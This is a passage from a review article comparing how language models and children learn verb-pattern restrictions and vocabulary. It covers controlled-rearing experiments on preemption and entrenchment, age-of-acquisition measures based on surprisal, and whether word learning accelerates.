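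Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, illustrate the puzzle with two sentences that hardly anyone has heard. English speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" but reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting". A child who used each verb only in the patterns she had heard it in would reject both sentences, and one who extended patterns freely would accept both. Linguists call this Baker's paradox, after C. L. Baker, who described the problem in 1979. It raises the questions of whether learners start with whole classes of verbs or with one verb at a time, and how they find out which verbs a pattern excludes.

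### Classes of verbs or single verbs

On the abstraction-first account, children are inclined from early on to connect sentence patterns with general meanings, such as one participant acting on another, and use these connections to learn new verbs. On the exemplar-first account, children first remember particular sentences, then slowly form general patterns as they hear more examples and draw analogies between them.

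Toddlers can match sentences containing invented verbs to videos, which supports early abstraction. *On the Structure and Source of Individual Differences in Toddlers' Comprehension* describes four studies by Gertner and colleagues in which children aged 21 and 25 months did this better than chance, although 21-month-olds say very few verbs. The exemplar-first account draws on children's speech. Young children often use a verb only with the nouns and in the structures they have heard it with, and they learn even basic word order gradually.

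Neither kind of evidence is decisive. A child may understand patterns she does not yet use, and she may say "eat" only with "apple" because she mostly talks about apples. "You can't happy me" shows that a child has generalized, but not whether she started from a general pattern or from a few remembered sentences.

Researchers can directly observe the beginning of learning in a language model. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed a small GPT-2 through 400,000 steps of training on web text. They took Wikipedia sentences containing verbs from four classes and cut each sentence off just before a noun, as in "Toby accordingly goes to the".

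| Class | Verbs | Sentence ends in | Expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dative | give, sell, grant | to the | A recipient |
| Motion | go, walk, flee | to the | A destination |
| Reciprocal | speak, meet, talk | with the | A partner |
| Spray-load | spray, load, smear | with the | A substance |

For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word probabilities over all its sentences. They then used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how different two verbs' averages were. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over every word x in the vocabulary, the divergence is

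D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

It is 0 if the model predicts exactly the same words after both verbs, and 1 if the two sets of predictions have no words in common. Suppose only two words are possible, with these invented probabilities:

| Verb | "public" | "airport" |
|---|---|---|
| give | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| sell | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| walk | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For "give" and "walk", M is 0.5 for both words. Each half of the formula then contains the same sum, 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), so the divergence is 0.28. For "give" and "sell" it is only 0.01, so this model treats those two verbs as similar and "walk" as different.

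Jian and Manning used divergence instead of accuracy because they wanted to know when learning begins. Accuracy can exaggerate small changes, and it sometimes falls before it rises, which leaves the starting point unclear. Divergence stays at zero until the model begins to treat two verbs differently. A rise in divergence shows that a difference exists, but not that it is correct.

Dative verbs began to differ from motion verbs about 50 training steps before verbs within either class began to differ from each other. For reciprocal and spray-load verbs, differences between and within the classes appeared at the same time. The difference between dative and motion verbs was largest at step 3,000, and the difference between reciprocal and spray-load verbs was largest at step 1,000, but differences within classes continued to increase until the end of training.

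This fits the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. But the model may have separated the two classes with little knowledge of the verbs. In "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the", a noun comes just before "to", whereas a motion verb often comes directly before it. The model may have learned only what usually follows "burritos to the" and "goes to the". Jian and Manning found a similar problem in another of their tests. The word "thinks" appeared in only one of two sets of sentences, and varying it reduced the effect. The class measure may also be more sensitive, because it is a statistical test over many pairs of verbs. It might detect a small but consistent difference before the average divergence within a class visibly rises, which could matter when the lead is only 50 steps.

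To check whether the text alone determines this order, Jian and Manning built a simple exemplar learner that counts which words occur near each verb. As it received more text, the dative verbs first became less alike, then more alike, and only then separated from the motion verbs. The order in GPT-2 therefore depends on how it learns as well as on the text. The comparison rules out simple counting but not every exemplar account, because exemplar-first accounts allow children to notice that two examples are similar, while this learner treats "airport" and "station" as unrelated words.

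The model also began to learn different kinds of pattern in the same order in three runs with different seeds. Before step 100 it started to distinguish transitive verbs from intransitive ones, as in "The truck hadn't astounded" and "The truck hadn't fallen". It began to learn the verb classes after step 100 and relative clauses at around step 1,000 or later. The median onset for relative clauses was step 950 with reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 with dative verbs, so the model did not learn them as one general pattern. Jian and Manning see this as sequential learning, in contrast to the parallel learning that Evanson and colleagues reported, and as broadly consistent with the order in children. They acknowledge that the order might simply follow how common each pattern is.

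The main limitation is that these results all come from one small model design trained on English web text written mostly by adults. Children hear much less language than the training text contains, and much of what they hear is about things they can see. The experiment shows that a learner with no built-in verb classes can separate classes very early. This makes the abstraction-first account more plausible for children, but it does not test the account on them.

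The model's classes may also be less abstract than people's. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught adults and several models an invented verb, "blork", using only active sentences, then tested whether they could place its subject and object correctly in passive sentences. In one experiment, the subjects were all white things and the objects all red things, a combination that fits no English verb. People did about as well on the passives as on the actives, but every model did worse on the passives. When the subjects were people and the objects were drinks, so that "blork" resembled "drink" or "sip", some models succeeded, though GPT-2 did not.

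Wilson and Frank analyzed 40 people in the first experiment after excluding 16 others, most of whom had not learned the active pattern well enough. The result therefore describes adults who had mastered the active sentences, and young children might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that these models extend a new verb largely by treating it like familiar verbs that occur with similar words, whereas adults can also extend one using only the relation between active and passive sentences.

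### Entrenchment and preemption

Two main proposals try to explain how learners find a pattern's limits without being corrected. Under entrenchment, every use of a verb in familiar patterns counts against using it in a new one. A child who has heard "laugh" many times, but never with an object, concludes that it does not take one. Under preemption, only uses of a competing pattern with the same meaning count as evidence. When someone causes a baby to laugh, adults say "Mom made the baby laugh", so the child infers that "Mom laughed the baby" is not possible. Preemption resembles the blocking account of the past tense, in which "went" prevents "goed", except that in preemption the evidence builds up gradually.

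*The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* adds a third influence, the meaning of the sentence pattern. A transitive sentence like "Dad boiled the water" implies that Dad caused the boiling directly. A joke does not cause giggling directly, so a child who has learned what the pattern implies will stop saying things like "The joke giggled him".

Preemption is hard to apply to words that have no regular competitor. *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?* discusses this objection using children's "unsqueeze" as an example. Adults might say "loosen", "release" or "let go" instead, but none of these means exactly the reverse of squeezing. Children also can't let every paraphrase rule out an alternative, because "take the wrapper off" and "unwrap" are both good English. Entrenchment avoids this difficulty, but an account based on it must explain why hearing a common verb in many patterns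 does not make every other pattern sound wrong.

Preemption and entrenchment are hard to separate in studies of people. Every instance of "made the baby laugh" is also a use of "laugh", so all the evidence for preemption is part of the evidence for entrenchment. Verbs that are common in the competing pattern also tend to be common overall. Researchers cannot record everything a person has heard, so they estimate both frequencies from general collections of text or speech.

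Studies disagree about the roles of entrenchment and preemption. In *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues, 2015), participants aged 5–6, 9–10 and 18–22 rated errors like "Daddy giggled the baby". The two older groups found errors less acceptable with verbs that are more frequent overall, as entrenchment predicts. The frequency of the closest competing pattern, which should matter under preemption, had no detectable effect in any group. But in 2025 Samara and colleagues taught people small artificial languages, and all five of their studies supported preemption, while three found no effect of entrenchment. Artificial languages let the researchers control everything the learners heard, but they are far simpler than English.

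Meaning may matter earlier than either kind of frequency. *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the Retreat from Overgeneralization* reports that, in a study of errors with "un-", children aged five and six were sensitive to the kind of meaning that "un-" verbs have, but not to preemption or entrenchment. Young children find it hard to judge sentences, though, so they may have known more than their judgments showed.

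### Removing the evidence

Controlled rearing allows researchers to separate the two proposals in a language model. They train models on versions of the same text from which they have removed different sentences, then compare what the models learn. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, did this with 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers from CHILDES. They studied six verbs that normally take no object:

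| Verb | Uses like "made her laugh" | All uses as a verb |
|---|---|---|
| go | 1,295 | 316,515 |
| laugh | 99 | 1,781 |
| cry | 49 | 6,166 |
| sleep | 33 | 8,614 |
| sneeze | 31 | 461 |
| smile | 15 | 724 |

For "laugh", they removed the 99 sentences like "She made me laugh" from one version of the text and 99 other uses, such as "He laughed", from another. Both versions therefore contain "laugh" equally often, but only the first lacks the evidence required for preemption. They did the same for each of the other verbs. In a separate, abstract condition, they removed either all 7,452 sentences of the "made her laugh" kind, whatever the verb, or an equal number of other uses. They reduced every word to its base form, so that "laughed" and "laughing" both counted as "laugh", and then trained five models with different seeds on each version.

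Wang and colleagues first trained models on the full text, to check that these learned the restriction at all. The models found sentences like "Tommy laugh Mary" less probable than "Tommy make Mary laugh", and had the opposite preference for verbs like "hit". To measure the effect of removing evidence, the researchers then looked only at the incorrect sentences, using 100 new ones for each verb. They calculated each model's average loss per word on them and compared the two versions:

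preemption effect = loss with competing sentences kept − loss with competing sentences removed

A positive number means that hearing "made me laugh" makes "laughed me" less probable than hearing the same number of other uses does.

For individual verbs, removing the competing sentences mostly made the errors less probable, the reverse of what preemption predicts. In the abstract condition, the effect was generally in the predicted direction but weak. If this abstract effect is real, the models learned that verbs of this type do not take an object from the combined evidence of phrases like "made her laugh" and "made him cry", although neither phrase alone counted against "laughed her".

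The verb-specific result is less conclusive than it looks, partly because the researchers could remove so few sentences. In a text of 26 million words, only 15 sentences with "smile" differed between the kept and removed versions. The researchers also counted sentences with "let", "get" and "have" as competitors, along with "make", but "let him sleep" does not mean causing someone to sleep, so it should not preempt "sleep him". When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without reducing words to their base forms, and with a tokenizer that could split words into pieces, the effects for "sneeze" and "smile" became positive. These points do not establish verb-specific preemption, but they suggest the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

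### Why a competitor might help

Wang and colleagues think the models treated the competing sentences as positive evidence. Verbs like "boil" and "move" occur in both patterns, as in "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil", so a model can learn that the two patterns go together. After seeing "made me laugh", it is then likely to treat "laughed me" as possible too. A learner has to notice that two patterns are similar before it can treat one as a replacement for the other, and these models may have learned only the similarity.

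In the abstract condition, the models trained without competing sentences could not learn the connection between the two patterns. That would explain why the negative effect disappeared, but not why it became positive. In another condition, Wang and colleagues removed the competing sentences only for intransitive verbs and kept those with verbs like "boil", so the models could still learn the connection. The effect stayed positive for most verbs, which favours a weak form of abstract preemption over a loss of positive evidence. Some sentences removed from the comparison version presumably had objects, which would push the effect in the same direction, although 7,452 sentences are a tiny part of about five million utterances.

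Wang and colleagues also measured a model's loss on the correct and incorrect test sentences for a verb before and after each training batch that contained a competing sentence for that verb. If preemption were at work, the two losses should move in opposite directions, but they mostly moved together. This is weaker evidence than the removal experiment, because "Tommy make Mary laugh" and "Tommy laugh Mary" share most of their words. Anything in the batch's roughly 8,000 tokens that made "Tommy" or "laugh" more probable would lower both losses.

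Other controlled-rearing experiments do show that models learn from related patterns. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) studied the choice between "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog". English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, and so did models trained on 88 million words. The preference weakened but remained when the researchers balanced the training text so that every dative sentence appeared in both orders. It also remained when they removed the datives. When they rearranged the remaining text so that long phrases increasingly came first everywhere, the models gradually lost the preference. A general tendency in English word order can therefore affect a model's preferences in a pattern it has never seen. However, the study tested the choice between two acceptable sentences,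 so it does not show how a model would learn to reject one.

### When the measure includes the competitor

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, reached the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues. Using 14 existing models, they measured how much more surprising an unusual sentence like "donated the library the books" is than the usual "donated the books to the library". In LLaMA-2 7B, the gap averaged 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a clear competing pattern and 0.91 bits for equally frequent verbs without one. They also trained a small GPT-2 further on ten dative verbs. Tripling the frequency of the usual pattern widened the gap by 0.73 bits, while tripling that of the unusual pattern narrowed it by only 0.29 bits. Guo and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as a sign that the usual pattern suppresses the unusual one, though they note that it may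 also reflect the imbalance already in the model's original training text.

Wang and colleagues object that the gap can widen without suppression. Suppose a model's surprisal for "Tommy laughed me" stays at 8 bits per word, while its surprisal for "Tommy made me laugh" falls from 6 to 5 because it has seen more such sentences. The gap grows from 2 bits to 3, but the error is as probable as before. When they applied the gap measure to their own models, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption, even though the errors had become more probable.

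This seems a serious problem for the extra-training experiment, and it also affects part of the human evidence. Guo and colleagues found that a verb's bias towards one dative pattern in text predicts people's preferences better than its overall frequency does (partial correlations of 0.58 and 0.12). But those people were choosing between the two patterns, and a strong preference for the usual sentence does not show how bad the other one sounds. The gap is still useful for predicting which sentence a speaker will choose, but it is less suited to explaining why children stop finding "laughed me" acceptable.

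### Passives and datives

The same issue arises with verbs that resist the passive. Leong and Linzen measured how much worse a passive sentence is than its active counterpart, which they call the passive drop. Across 28 verbs, the drops for models trained on 100 million words of web text correlated strongly with those for adults (about 0.9). On a broader set of 475 verbs from an earlier study, the correlation was only 0.42, partly because the human ratings were less consistent.

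To test whether frequency causes these differences, Leong and Linzen removed most of the passive sentences containing verbs like "drop" and retrained the models. One version kept only 18 of the 1,146 passives with "drop", giving the verb the same ratio of actives to passives as "last". The passive drop increased for every verb they altered, but in most cases it stayed well below that of verbs like "last". Frequency therefore explains only part of the differences. The experiment also does not show that active sentences count as evidence against the passive, because removing passives takes away direct evidence that the passive is possible.

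Their next experiment came closer to testing that by adding an invented verb to the training text in up to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. The more often the verb appeared, the larger its passive drop became, as entrenchment predicts. But the models also assigned higher probabilities to sentences with the verb in general as it became more frequent, so the drop may have grown because active sentences gained more than passive ones. Preemption could predict the same result, because the active is a natural competitor of the passive.

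The effect of meaning was inconsistent. Some linguists argue that a verb can be passive if its object undergoes a change, as a dropped cup does. When Leong and Linzen put "cost" and "resemble" into active sentences originally written with verbs like "drop", the passives of both verbs became more acceptable to the models, but the passive of "last" did not consistently improve. With the invented verb, the passive drop was slightly larger when the verb's objects were strongly affected, which is the opposite of what the linguists' account predicts, although the paper's general discussion reports the predicted effect. The evidence that such meanings help models learn the passive therefore comes mainly from "cost" and "resemble".

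Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, tested Baker's paradox more directly, with dative verbs. They trained small models on about four million words of speech to children, in which 26 verbs appeared in only one of the two dative patterns. Twelve of these verbs allow both patterns in adult English, so the other pattern was missing by accident, while the remaining 14 allow only one. The models extended the first group to the missing pattern more readily than the second, so something in the text helped them distinguish accidental gaps from real ones. Misra and Kim chose their model's design partly by its performance on this test, so the result shows that such a learner is possible but not that most models would do the same.

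Misra and Kim then taught the models an invented verb, "pilk", from a single sentence in one dative pattern and measured how readily they used it in the other. The results depended on the details of that sentence, such as whether the phrases were pronouns and whether earlier conversation had mentioned them. The phrase directly after the verb mattered most. Misra and Kim offer this as a prediction about children and designed experiments to test it. If it is right, two children who hear a new verb equally often in the same pattern could still draw different conclusions about which other patterns it can be used in.

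### What text leaves out

Preemption depends on knowing what a speaker could have said instead. A child who sees her father tickling the baby and hears "Daddy made the baby laugh" can tell that he caused the laughter, so she has a reason to wonder why nobody said "Daddy laughed the baby". A model trained only on transcripts gets the words without the scene and may therefore lack the information that makes one pattern an alternative to the other. If so, its failure to show preemption is weak evidence about whether children use it.

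Children also have reasons to talk that the models lack. A child who wants an adult to understand her may notice when the adult rephrases her request, and Leong and Linzen suggest that such rephrasings could help her learn. They add that their models learn what an affected object is only from which words occur together, whereas a child has seen things break and fall. The models' success with "blork" and drinks shows that text carries some information about meaning, but knowing which verbs are similar is different from knowing what a speaker meant on a particular occasion.

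An earlier network by Ambridge and Blything did show both preemption and entrenchment, but researchers had prepared descriptions of verb meanings for it. This fits the idea that language models lack the necessary information about meaning, although that network differed from a language model in many other ways. A better test would repeat Wang and colleagues' removals with a model that also receives information about what is happening. CHILDES includes some notes about the child's surroundings, which their models did not use. If their models lacked the necessary information about meaning, removing "made the baby laugh" should make "laughed the baby" more probable in the new model.

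## The order and speed of learning words

Parents can easily report whether their toddler says "laugh", but it is hard to find out whether she knows that "laugh" takes no object. Researchers therefore have word-learning data for tens of thousands of children, far more than they have for any sentence pattern. Comparisons with these data show that language models learn words in a very different order from children. It is harder to establish whether models also differ in how their learning speeds up with experience.

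### Parent checklists

Most of the data come from the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories, checklists of roughly 400 to 700 words. Parents mark each word their child "understands" or "understands and says", and researchers in many countries pool the completed lists in Wordbank, an open database. In the checklist data used in *Multiplex lexical networks reveal patterns in early word acquisition in children*, by 16 months 93% of children say "mommy", 64% say "ball" and 14% say "chair".

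A word's age of acquisition is usually defined as the age at which half of children say it. To estimate it, researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the share of children who say the word at each age. *Child-oriented word associations improve models of early word learning* did this with checklists for 5,520 American children aged 16 to 30 months. It could not estimate an age for 51 words because fewer than half of the children said them even at 30 months. These ages describe a population, so an individual child may learn the words in a different order.

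Parents pick words from a list and report only what their child does now, which is easier than remembering the child's first words. Their mistakes about individual words largely average out over thousands of children, but a bias that all parents share would not. For example, parents might overlook function words, such as "the" and "if".

### What makes a word early

Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages*, combined checklists for over 32,000 children across ten languages with word counts from speech to children and adult ratings of the words' meanings. They estimated how much each property of a word changes the odds that a child knows it, with the other properties held constant. The table shows their average coefficients as percentages, for an increase of one standard deviation in each property.

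| Property of the word | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| More frequent in speech to children | +26% |
| More concrete | +20% |
| More often an utterance by itself | +19% |
| More often at the end of an utterance | +14% |
| Occurs in longer utterances | −13% |
| Contains more sounds | −27% for saying it, −7% for understanding it |

The pattern was similar across the ten languages but varied between kinds of word. Concreteness mattered most for nouns, and frequency mattered most for predicates (verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Children learned function words earlier if the words were short or occurred in short utterances.

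Within a word class, frequency clearly affects when children learn a word, but it is a poor guide to the order of all words together, because children learn the very frequent function words late. *It's All in the Interaction* (2024) found that the effect of frequency depends on imageability, which is how easily a word calls up a mental picture. Children learn very frequent words early only if they are also easy to picture, and easily pictured words early only if they are also very frequent. Toddlers hear "if" constantly, for example, but it is hard to picture.

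The difference in the last row of the table suggests that long words are difficult mainly because they are hard to say. The figure for understanding is less reliable, though. As *It's All in the Interaction* points out, parents can recall hearing a child say a word, but they have to infer understanding from how the child reacts to whole utterances.

### Reading an age from a surprisal curve

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2022) used surprisal to measure when language models learn words, in place of the checklists that parents fill in for children. They took 611 checklist words and found up to 512 occurrences of each in text the models had not trained on. They averaged each model's surprisal for each word over these occurrences at about 200 checkpoints, then fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's averages. They counted a word as learned when the curve crossed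 the halfway point between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word.

For the word "for" in one of their models, a random guess has a surprisal of 14.9 bits and the lowest value was 4.4, so the cutoff is (14.9 + 4.4)/2 = 9.65 bits. Suppose that the fitted curve for a word with these values is

surprisal after n steps = 4.4 + 10.5 / (1 + n/1,000)

where the 1,000 is invented.

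| Training step | Surprisal | Share of the fall still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 bits | 91% |
| 500 | 11.4 bits | 67% |
| 1,000 | 9.65 bits | 50% |
| 2,000 | 7.9 bits | 33% |
| 10,000 | 5.4 bits | 9% |

This word's age of acquisition is step 1,000, when the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 800 where it belongs, compared with 1 in 21 at its best. The cutoff also depends on how well the model eventually predicts the word, so, as with the 90% rule for grammatical skills, a model can reach the cutoff early on a word it never learns to predict well.

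Using the midpoint of the fitted curve would avoid choosing endpoints, but it can give absurd results. The fitted curve for the word "for" had an upper limit of 156,753.5 bits, which put its midpoint at less than a billionth of a training step. The choice of cutoff mattered less, since nearly all the significant effects kept their direction when Chang and Bergen replaced the halfway cutoff with others at 10% intervals.

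### Which words models learn first

Chang and Bergen trained four models on about 850 million tokens from books and Wikipedia. GPT-2 and an LSTM predicted each word from the words before it, while BERT and a two-way LSTM also used the words after it. The percentages in the table are shares of the variation in age of acquisition.

| Property | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher frequency | Earlier; explains 1% alone | Earlier; explains 91–94% alone |
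| Longer utterances | Later | Later, except in the one-way LSTM |
| More letters | Later | Earlier |
| More concrete | Earlier | No clear effect |
| Word class | Nouns first, function words last | Verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words in GPT-2 and the one-way LSTM; no clear effect in the others |
| All five together | 43% | 92–95% |

The models learned words almost entirely in order of frequency. Their first words include "a", "and", "of" and "the", while children's include "mommy", "ball", "woof" and "yum". "Yum" was among the last words the models learned.

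Some of this contrast comes from the training text, since "yum" is rare in books and Wikipedia. The checklist words' frequencies in that text correlated at 0.78 with their frequencies in speech to children. But the text cannot explain why concreteness had no effect within the models. If concrete words were easier to learn from the words around them, the models should have learned them early too. Children must get this advantage from something else, such as seeing and handling the things that words name. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) could help test this explanation, because it applies the same kind of age measure to models that receive pictures of a scene before and after an action.

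The effect of word length is odder, because the models had no information about how many letters a word contains. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words tend to have more meanings, which would make them harder to predict. For children, the ease of saying a short word may outweigh this disadvantage.

### From single words to word pairs

All four models learned overall word frequencies before word pairs, as the Pythia models did in the tests on random text. Learning frequencies first made their predictions for rare words worse than random guesses. A word that occurs once in a million words has a surprisal of 19.9 bits if a model uses frequency alone, compared with 14.9 bits for a random guess. The models' surprisal for "lollipop" rose in this way before it fell.

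To check that this was a general stage, Chang and Bergen measured how far the models' predictions were from two simple sets of probabilities, one based on single-word frequencies and the other on pairs of neighbouring words. The models approached both at first, as expected, because the two overlap. They then moved away from single-word frequencies while still approaching the word-pair probabilities, and finally moved away from those too. An LSTM might be expected to rely on neighbouring words because it reads words in order, but GPT-2 and BERT start with random codes for word position and have no built-in reason to do so. The sequence therefore seems to come from learning to predict text rather than from a particular design.

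Children do not start with the most frequent words, at least in what they say. They say "ball" before "the", even though "the" is more frequent.

### Does a model's order help predict children's?

Surprisal in suitable contexts may be too narrow a measure of word knowledge. A model that expected "dog" everywhere would have low surprisal for it even if it had not learned where the word belongs. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) therefore compared nine measures in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*. The measures covered contexts where a word occurs, contexts where it does not, or both, and some also compared the model's probabilities with those of a much larger model. They trained GPT-2 models on three collections of text, ranging from 29 million tokens of child-directed speech to about 600 million words of mixed text. For the 305 words tested, no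 measure gave a learning order that correlated above 0.31 with the ages at which children acquire them.

A weak overall correlation might still hide useful information, so Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, tested whether a model's learning order improves a prediction of when children learn words that is already based on frequency, concreteness and word class. They found no improvement using AIC, which falls when a better fit outweighs the penalty for an extra predictor. They had decided beforehand to count only a fall of more than 2 as an improvement, and AIC rose by 0.66. After they accounted for the other properties, the model's order had a correlation of −0.085 with the ages at which children learned the words, which explains less than 1% of the remaining variation.

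Feng and Frank also looked at individual children, using 65 checklists from 20 children whose families had recorded speech at home. Training a model on recordings from a child's own home gave it a small advantage in identifying the words that child could say, 0.023 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Word frequency alone gave a gain of 0.030, and after controlling for frequency, the model's advantage became a disadvantage of 0.015.

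Other researchers use a different test, the surprisal of a finished model. In Chang and Bergen's data, a word's lowest surprisal and its age of acquisition correlated at about 0.9, but only at 0.22 to 0.46 after they adjusted both for frequency. A finished model's surprisal mainly measures how predictable a word is in the language, and is weak evidence of when the model learned it.

Portelance, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Age of Acquisition for Children's Early Vocabulary in Five Languages*, found the best evidence that a word's predictability in context matters for when children learn it. They used LSTMs and simpler models to calculate the surprisal of words in speech to children, which is lower for more predictable words. Among words of similar frequency and concreteness, children learned the more predictable predicates and function words earlier, but there was no such relation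 for nouns. An earlier paper, *Predicting Age of Acquisition in Early Word Learning Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, also found that surprisal was a good predictor for function words and predicates. In the 2023 study, children also said the same predicate earlier in languages where it was more predictable. Its meaning was roughly constant across languages, so concreteness is unlikely to explain the difference.

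*From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026), a Spanish study of 225 nouns, used three existing language models and placed each noun either in one fixed sentence or in real utterances to children. Frequency in speech to children had a rank correlation of −0.59 with age of acquisition, and frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variation. None of the six surprisal measures added more than 1.1 percentage points, and none of these gains was statistically reliable. These results probably do not contradict the findings above, because the study tested only nouns, and Portelance and colleagues found no relation for nouns either.

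Portillo López also found that surprisal from one of these models predicted how long 45 adults looked at words while reading, even when the model received only the three preceding words. The model had therefore learned something relevant to how people process Spanish, but predicting adult reading well is weak evidence that a model learns as children do.

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) reported in *Baby Scale* that the probabilities their models gave to words correlated with children's word learning. However, their regression used these probabilities instead of word frequency. Since the two are closely related, the probabilities can predict learning well without adding any information beyond frequency. Feng and Frank later kept frequency in the prediction and found no improvement.

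These results suggest that a word's predictability helps children learn verbs and function words, perhaps because the surrounding sentence provides clues to their meaning. They give no good reason to think that models themselves learn words in an order similar to children's.

### Growing drops

The number of words a child says increases faster and faster in her second year. This can happen even if she isn't getting better at learning. Suppose she learns a word once she has heard it enough times, and some words take more hearings than others. If few words take a small number of hearings and many take a moderate number, she will learn many words at around the same time, though each hearing contributes the same amount.

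Michael Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* tests whether the drops themselves get bigger. His model gives each child an ability θ and each word a difficulty δ. The probability that the child says the word is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

and her ability grows with her age t in months:

θ = ξ + κ ln(t/18) + ln H

Here ξ is the child's general learning efficiency, and H is her waking hours per month, which the model sets at 365. The exponent κ (kappa, unrelated to the agreement measure of the same name) determines how fast ability grows. If κ is 1, every drop is the same size, and if κ is greater than 1, later drops are bigger.

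The model assumes that children hear the same amount of speech each month, so a child's experience doubles when her age does. This doubling multiplies the odds that she says a word, P/(1 − P), by 2^κ, which is 2 if κ is 1 and 1,024 if κ is 10.

| Chance that she says the word now | After experience doubles, κ = 1 | After experience doubles, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 91% |
| 10% | 18% | 99% |
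| 50% | 67% | 99.9% |

A rise from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81. A word at 10% when a child is 18 months old would reach 90% when she was 28 months old if κ were 10, but not until she was 121 years old if κ were 1.

Frank fitted the model to checklists from 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, with at least three per child. One checklist would not be enough to tell whether a child with a large vocabulary had learned efficiently all along or accelerated recently. The table also gives estimates from the curve-fitting method that Frank used for language models, applied to the share of children who did not yet say each word.

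| Learners | Number of children | κ, main model | κ, method used for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Thal | 639 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| English, Smith | 152 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| English, Marchman | 162 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 | – | – | 1.2 |

The estimates in the last column are lower partly because they pool children who learn at different rates, which flattens the curves. κ varied widely between children, but the model's estimate was above 1 for 99.5% of them. Allowing for acceleration improved the prediction of a later checklist for 92% of the Norwegian children with five earlier ones.

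For language models, κ measures how steeply surprisal falls. In the invented curve above, the share of the fall still to come is 1/(1 + n/1,000), so κ is 1. If κ were 10, n/1,000 would be raised to the tenth power, and the model would complete 0.1% of the fall by step 500 and 99.9% by step 2,000.

Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, roughly what a child hears by the age of three. In the "training" runs, he tested the models at checkpoints during 20 passes through the full text. Because these models saw the same sentences repeatedly, he also trained a "developmental" series of separate models on 18 different amounts of text, from half a million to 24 million words, using ten seeds for each. Neither method showed acceleration, and κ was close to 1 in both. Chang and Bergen's four models gave similar values, so the result does not depend on GPT-2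 or on speech to children.

Frank also calculated the proportion of the remaining avoidable loss that a learner removes as its data grow. For GPT-2 this was constant, at about 20% for each doubling of the text, whereas for children it rose with age. Both results follow largely from the curves he fitted, because a power law always gives a constant proportion and his model of children gives a rising one whenever κ is high.

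### What a steep curve means

A checklist records only whether a child says a word, while a surprisal curve tracks a gradual decline. This difference affects κ even when Frank uses the same method to fit both.

Suppose researchers trained GPT-2 many times with different seeds and recorded, in each run, whether surprisal for a word had fallen below the cutoff. If the runs crossed the cutoff at step 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 100 steps, about 10% would have learned the word by step 870 and 90% by step 1,130. The share of runs that had learned the word would rise with a κ of about 17, even if the surprisal curve within every run had a κ of 1.

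The same could happen with children. If a child needs to hear a word 100 times before she says it, and hears it at random moments but at a constant average rate, the time this takes also has a standard deviation of about 10% of its mean. That again gives a κ of about 17, even though each exposure contributes the same amount. Frank's formula fixes the amount of randomness in advance, so any extra steepness is counted as acceleration. The model in *A Computational Model Associating Learning Process, Word Attributes, and Age of Acquisition* (Hidaka, 2013) separates the two possibilities by letting both the number of exposures a word requires and changes in the learning rate affect when children learn it.

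Differences between words are better evidence that children's learning accelerates. Suppose every word took the same amount of learning, and a child learned the same amount each time she heard one. If she learned one word at 18 months, she would learn a word ten times rarer at 15 years. With a κ of 10, she would learn it at 23 months. Frank estimates that children hear later-learned words far fewer times before saying them. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" a day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

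The checklists probably exaggerate this trend, because they contain words that many young children know. A rare word is likely to be listed only if it is unusually easy, like "yum". Frank found that κ hardly changed when he used only some of the listed words, but this check cannot correct for words that were never on the list. Acceleration in children seems likely, but the estimates of 10.6 to 13.3 are much less certain than their narrow statistical margins suggest.

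Part of the rise may also come from children getting better at speaking. A child who has understood fifty words for months may start saying many of them once she can pronounce them, and her checklist would show a burst of learning. Frank acknowledges that the checklists include such changes. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) points out that surprisal depends on the sentence, since a simple word like "dog" can be unexpected in one and obvious in another, whether or not the learner knows it. Surprisal is also almost exactly the quantity that training reduces. The paper proposes testing whether a model can tell real words from invented ones, which is closer to testing whether it knows a word.

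### Maturation or learning to learn

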